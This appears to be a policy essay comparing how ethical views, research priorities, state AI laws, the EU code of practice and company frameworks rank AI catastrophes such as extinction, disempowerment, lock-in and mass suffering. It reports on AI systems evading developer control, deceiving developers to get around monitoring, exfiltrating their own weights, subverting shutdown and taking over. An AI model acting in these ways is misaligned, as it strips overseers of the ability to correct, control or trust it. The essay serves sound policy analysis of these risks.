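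On the other side, several participants thought total extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority, or that few people were preparing for the decisions that would follow if it were avoided. Others doubted that survival would be good. Charlie Harrison warned that the future could be very bad if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock. Michael St Jules did not think it valuable in itself to ensure that future beings exist, but thought that if they did exist, their enormous numbers would make their welfare a priority.

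St Jules's argument follows directly from a view about population ethics, while Buck's depends mainly on tractability. Probability mattered to other voters. One participant put the chance of extinction within five years above 50% without further action, and thought many opponents would change their minds if they agreed with that forecast.

### Priorities for people who put suffering first

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) examines what follows if preventing bad things matters most in practice. Suppose 10% of possible futures continue life on Earth as it is today, and another 10% spread intense suffering through space. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than reducing the chance of the second kind from 10% to 9%. On downside-focused views, preventing the worst futures therefore takes priority over creating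 the best ones.

Preventing extinction by pandemics or nuclear war looks much less promising, because humanity might then settle space and multiply suffering there. Gloor thinks there is about an 80% to 93% chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space settlement, since humanity would probably rebuild. Preventing one would therefore make settlement only somewhat more likely. It would also avoid the risk of rebuilding under worse institutions, which is a benefit even to people who put reducing suffering first. Gloor tentatively concludes that this benefit does not fully offset the extra risk of suffering in space.

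Alignment differs because an unaligned AI could settle space without humans. It might create workers that suffer, or run simulations of evolution detailed enough for the simulated animals to feel pain. An AI that cared about suffering would avoid much of this. Gloor therefore thinks alignment is probably good by the standards of people who put suffering first, but warns about near misses, where an AI has almost the right values. Such an AI may be more likely to create conscious beings than one with random values, and could still misjudge which of them suffer. Rival AIs could also use threats of suffering against it because it cared about suffering.

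Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that alignment with human intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. People might use a perfectly obedient AI for cruel purposes. The guide acknowledges that the worst of these futures seem much less likely than human extinction, which lowers their priority for anyone who does not weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness.

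Gloor suggests that a view clearly favours preventing suffering if it treats reducing extreme suffering as at least 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. MacAskill estimates that moral uncertainty supports a weight of about 4 to 10. In the worked example, a weight of 4 is enough to rank limited mass suffering below extinction. MacAskill still suspects that pursuing the best futures generally deserves higher priority than preventing mass suffering, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than terrible outcomes and thinks terrible outcomes are hard to prevent.

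Gloor disputes the common reply that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Gloor argues that this works only if careful and compassionate people are in charge, in which case most of the danger has already passed. It offers little protection against futures in which such people have lost control. The Center for Reducing Suffering compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose prizes include terrible outcomes. Making those outcomes less likely improves every ticket, so it helps whether or not one favors preventing extinction.

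Gloor does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction. Most people want humanity to continue, and Gloor thinks cooperation with them matters even to someone whose own values give survival little weight.

### Five research programmes

Alignment and preventing AI-assisted coups are high priorities under most rankings, because they protect people alive today as well as the long-term future. The case for the other three programmes in the table depends more on how someone compares the outcomes.

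| Programme | Gains priority if | Loses priority if |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | AI successors would be worthless or miserable, or human self-rule matters in itself | AI successors would probably flourish and their welfare counts in full |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | People now alive or human continuity come first | Another civilisation would replace humanity, or the future would be worse than nothing |
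| Preventing AI-assisted coups | Domination is bad in itself, or mediocre futures fall far short of the best | Only misery counts and the regime's subjects would be content |
| Welfare of digital minds | Their welfare counts, especially their suffering | Only humans count, or digital minds feel nothing |
| Avoiding conflict between AI systems | Suffering counts far more than happiness | Suffering and happiness count equally and the worst conflicts are very unlikely |

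A change in ranking can favour one kind of alignment research over another. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) distinguishes AI whose goal is to do good (value-alignment), AI that lets people correct it (corrigibility) and safeguards that stop AI from doing harm whatever its goals (control). Control can prevent a takeover, but it does nothing to improve the future if a takeover happens anyway. Value-alignment could still help then, for instance if the AI that seized power let people govern themselves on Earth. Forethought therefore gives value-alignment more weight than people concerned only with preventing takeover would.

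Gloor, by contrast, argues that early systems should not try to capture human values in full, because mistakes could lead to a near miss. Forethought suggests that AI should be uncertain about ethics and able to revise its views, which partly avoids this problem because the AI might correct its errors. But Forethought acknowledges that an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder to keep corrigible. Someone who mainly fears losing the best future has more reason to accept this trade-off than someone who mainly fears mass suffering.

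Corrigibility can also make coups easier, because an AI that obeys its operators may obey them when they try to seize power. Forethought describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI that is good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Developers could train AI to follow the law and refuse to assist a coup, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers. These measures are valuable even on the total view, which ranks lock-in as less bad than extinction in the worked example, because lock-in still loses 80% of the good future's value.

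The case for preventing pandemics is strong even without a theory about the distant future, because billions of people could die. Its long-term importance is less certain. At the symposium, Mogensen considered an engineered pandemic perhaps the main way intelligent life from Earth could end, because he doubted that another species would develop a technological culture. Forethought thinks another species probably would, but argues that a pandemic that killed billions could destroy democracies and leave the survivors less cooperative and less open to moral change. Pandemics that fall short of extinction are much more likely than those that cause it, so preventing them could also matter for long-term flourishing.

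Work on the welfare of digital minds could affect more beings than any other programme if, as Forethought expects, nearly all future beings are digital. Researchers can study which systems have experiences, ask companies to adopt welfare policies and work out what legal rights AI should have. Some of these rights could conflict with human self-rule. If digital minds could vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon hold almost all political power. A utilitarian might accept this if digital minds used that power well, but someone who values human control would see it as a route to human disempowerment. Protecting digital minds from suffering raises fewer difficulties, because it does not require giving AI power over humans.

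Research on conflict between AI systems includes work on bargaining and on how AI should respond to threats. The greatest danger is that one system might try to make another give in by creating suffering or threatening to. Gloor thinks this research could be highly effective at reducing suffering, and a system that settles disputes peacefully would also waste fewer resources. People with other moral views therefore also have reason to support it, but it can be a leading priority for those who put suffering first.

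Recent shifts in priorities may reflect changes in the probability and tractability of outcomes rather than new moral views about how bad they are. Hutchinson observes that people concerned with the long-term future now pay less attention to extinction and more to extreme concentration of power among humans. Possible reasons include better progress on alignment than some expected, AI development slow enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, and weaker checks on power in the United States. Hutchinson also suspects that social influence played a part, since it is easier to build a coalition around preventing concentration of power.

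Neglect may also explain some of the shift. AlgorithmWatch reports that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour into AI safety as into work on AI-enabled concentration of power. He also described a survey at a February 2026 meeting on existential security that asked where to assign a highly capable person. The 16 respondents ranked concentration of power first among nine areas, misaligned AI second, biological risks fifth and AI welfare seventh. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

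### Spreading money across worldviews

A funder who is unsure which ranking is right can divide its money among several worldviews (sets of moral and factual beliefs that lead to different priorities) and spend each share on that worldview's priorities. Open Philanthropy calls this worldview diversification.

Diminishing returns are one reason to diversify. Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend, with 60% credence in a worldview that favours preventing extinction and 40% in one that favours preventing mass suffering. If both worldviews have equal stakes and every dollar does as much good as the last, expected value is highest when the whole budget goes to preventing extinction. But if each doubling of spending on a cause adds the same amount of value, the best split is $60 million for preventing extinction and $40 million for preventing mass suffering.

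This result assumes equal stakes. If 100 times as much value is at stake under the worldview that favours preventing extinction, the same calculation allocates $99.3 million to that worldview. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not guarantee a balanced portfolio. The funder also needs a reason to limit the influence of worldviews with enormous stakes, such as doubt that their units of value are comparable.

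Giving each worldview its own budget can also waste money when their aims conflict. A fund that supported both charities in Pettigrew's example would pay one to reduce the risk of extinction and the other to increase it. Gloor instead favours a portfolio mostly of projects that several moral views support, with few that any of them considers harmful. Advocates of different worldviews could bargain over the rest, as in a moral parliament. For example, those who put suffering first might accept spending on pandemics if the others funded alignment research designed to avoid the worst failures.

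## Which outcomes laws and company policies count as catastrophes

Legislators face much the same problem as a funder with several worldviews. They have to agree on which harms trigger legal duties, even if they would never agree on why those harms are bad. Their definitions amount to a crude two-level ranking, in which each harm either counts as a catastrophe or doesn't.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

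California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

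- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Lawmakers changed the thresholds before finalizing these laws. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as 100 people. New York's RAISE Act also began with 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education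 (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Illinois has since passed a law with a "virtually identical" definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Each pair of thresholds implies an exchange rate between people and property. At 50 people or $1 billion, one death or serious injury counts as much as $20 million of damage. At 100 people or $1 billion, the rate is $10 million, about the value the US government places on saving a life. These rates are a by-product of choosing round numbers, and they treat a death and a serious injury alike, so they are poor evidence of anyone's moral views.

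The definition makes no distinctions above the threshold. It counts both an explosion that kills 51 people and a pandemic that kills everyone as catastrophes, and it does not reflect the moral difference Parfit saw between killing 99% of humanity and killing 100%.

Classifying an outcome as a catastrophe also has modest consequences. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California has no substantive safety standard that a model must meet before release. Developers must plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents, but they don't have to show that their models are safe.

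### The four outcomes under the state laws

Human extinction would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths, but it counts as a catastrophe only if it happens in certain ways. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and come to outnumber human voters. Landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining humans starve. Near the end, machines kill some violent protesters, which might meet the definition. Before those killings, there may be no single incident that qualifies, and robots acting within their legal rights are not really evading anyone's control.

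A threshold based on deaths also excludes extinction without killing, which could happen if an AI persuaded everyone to stop having children. Someone with a further-loss view would consider this an enormous omission. Critch and Tsimerman also leave out falling birth rates, because they consider mass killing more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

The definition covers permanent human disempowerment only if it causes enough deaths, injuries or damage. It would exclude a case where an AI escaped human control and then kept everyone safe and prosperous.

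Value lock-in may not count as a catastrophe under the law even when many people die. Suppose a general uses obedient AI drones to seize power and kills thousands. The drones have not evaded their user's control, and if the general's officers supervise them, they are not acting without human oversight. Unless the plotters use a weapon of mass destruction, none of the three routes clearly applies. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it would be even less likely to cover a regime that took power through legal means.

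Under SB 53, suffering counts only as serious injury to people. Immense suffering that an AI caused among farm animals could qualify as a catastrophe only if their owners lost more than $1 billion. The same might be true of digital minds that somebody owned, because the law's definition of property includes intangible property.

The rules on reporting cover somewhat more outcomes. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if this harms nobody, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That risk is still defined by the original thresholds for deaths and damage.

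These definitions are narrower than the concerns behind them. Neither SB 53 nor the New York law counts loss of control over AI as a catastrophe in itself. Yet SB 53's findings list it among the dangers of advanced AI, along with hacking and biological attacks. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* quotes a warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI".

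### Loss of control in Europe and Congress

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, not by a death toll. That impact can come from a model's reach or from negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers who sign it should apply this definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

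The code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which doesn't require any deaths. Its deadlines for reporting incidents don't follow a ranking by deaths either. A developer has five days to report that a model has copied its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of secure storage, but ten days to report that a model was involved in a death. The shorter deadline probably reflects how quickly an escaped model could spread, rather than a judgement that its escape is worse than a death.

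The code comes closest to covering value lock-in and non-human suffering where it lists "concentration of power" and "non-human welfare" among the examples developers draw on when they look for other systemic risks. Developers must also consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which is central to lock-in. These provisions are weaker than the duty to assess loss of control, because developers decide for themselves whether to add such risks to their own list of systemic risks. The code doesn't specify whether "non-human" extends beyond animals to digital minds.

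US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues quote the bill's definition of loss of control, which covers an AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend, "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", or simply behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming". A Congress lasts two years, so the bill could still be pending in autumn 2026 without being reintroduced.

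This definition includes disempowerment by a disobedient AI, but it also seems to include a chatbot that ignores a request for a shorter answer. It doesn't cover lock-in under human rulers, because their AI would be obeying them.

### Company thresholds

AI companies have set much higher thresholds than the states have. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and has revised the policy several times since. An incident that killed 500 people could count as a catastrophe under California law but fall short of both companies' figures.

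OpenAI's framework also considers whether a harm is measurable, and whether it is either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Lock-in is the clearest example of an irremediable harm, but it would count as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did vast economic damage.

Google DeepMind's policy is a partial exception. Stix and colleagues report that it commits the company to assessing capabilities that could help an AI "undermine human control". Because this commitment concerns what a model can do, the company can act on it before anyone has died.

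| Definition | Human extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Value lock-in | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, if it comes from a single incident of a listed kind | Only through deaths, injuries or damage | Only through deaths, injuries or damage of a listed kind | Only as serious injury to people |
| EU code of practice | Yes, through several of the risks | Partly, as loss of control of a model | Only as an example to consider | Only as an example to consider |
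| "Loss of control" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Only if a disobedient AI causes it | Only if a disobedient AI causes it | Only if a disobedient AI causes it | Only if a disobedient AI causes it |
| OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2023) | Yes, if it involves mass death | Only through deaths, injuries or damage | Only through deaths, injuries or damage | Only through deaths, injuries or damage |

Sudden mass death is therefore the outcome that these laws and policies cover best. In Europe and in the Senate bill, loss of control counts as a catastrophe in its own right. The concentration of power and the welfare of non-humans appear only as examples in the European code.

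### Why thresholds count deaths

Deaths and damage are easy to verify. Under the RAISE Act, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and failing to report can cost it up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company can usually find out within three days whether people have died, but it could not confirm that quickly whether humanity had permanently lost its influence over the future.

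People with very different moral views can also support such a threshold. Almost every moral theory condemns killing 50 people, and so do even most pro-extinctionists. A law against comfortable disempowerment would require legislators to agree that domination gravely harms even people who live well, which anyone who accepts the benevolent ruler objection would dispute.

A low threshold can also give early warning. An AI capable of killing everyone might first cause a smaller disaster, so a law that applies at 50 deaths could help prevent extinction even if it doesn't mention it. The threshold therefore doesn't show that legislators consider 50 deaths comparable to the end of humanity.

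Legislators may also want to start with what they can observe. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while acting too late can leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

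That argument is stronger if governments revisit their definitions. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

A broad definition also has drawbacks. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear idea of what loss of control means, some people will "cry wolf" over minor failures and others will dismiss the whole danger as speculative. The Senate bill's definition is broad enough that this could easily happen.

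### A loss of control with no death toll

The main objection to these thresholds is that they would miss a gradual loss of control, such as the slow handover of decisions that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Nobody dies in such a handover, so a warning system based on deaths would not trigger until it was too late to reverse the process. If permanent disempowerment is a serious moral loss in itself, the law would then have missed a catastrophe.

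Measuring harm in money could make this worse. Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a stand-in for severity when they compare scenarios. A society that grew richer while its members lost influence would seem to be doing well on such a measure.

The European definition offers a partial remedy, because developers can test whether they can still correct a model or shut it down. But people might be able to shut down any single model and still be unable to manage if all of them were shut down at once. Governments could check for that dependence more directly, for example by testing whether courts or power grids could run for a week without AI. Enforcement would be harder than under present laws, which place duties on the developer of a particular model. If thousands of organisations each hand over a few decisions to AI, no single developer has caused the resulting dependence.

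California's AI rules may soon rely less on death counts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for independent testing, wider incident reporting and emergency powers to shut models down. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. The state could impose this cap before anyone was harmed, and the announcement cites a possible loss of human control over AI development as one reason to act. These proposals are not law, and none of them addresses people losing influence to AI systems that work as intended.

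### Extinction and human control in public statements

Public statements often cover fewer outcomes than laws because they have room for only one. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement names only extinction. Critch and Tsimerman note that its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom they describe as the three most cited AI researchers in history.

The statement compares extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with other outcomes of AI. Someone who thought permanent tyranny or mass suffering would be worse could have signed it without contradiction. Critch and Tsimerman similarly explain in their paper on mass killing that leaving out other ethical problems is not a judgement about how much those problems matter. But readers who see only the statement may reasonably conclude that experts rank extinction first.

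China's account of the November 2026 talks on AI between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen focused on a different outcome, disempowerment by AI. It said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This wording rules out disempowerment by AI but is compatible with lock-in, since AI that obeyed a permanent dictatorship would still be under human control. That may be part of its appeal, because governments with opposed political systems can accept it without agreeing on which people should rule.

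The American account was narrower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Such a rule could prevent an automated war that nobody chose, but it would not stop a human commander from ordering a massacre or a coup.
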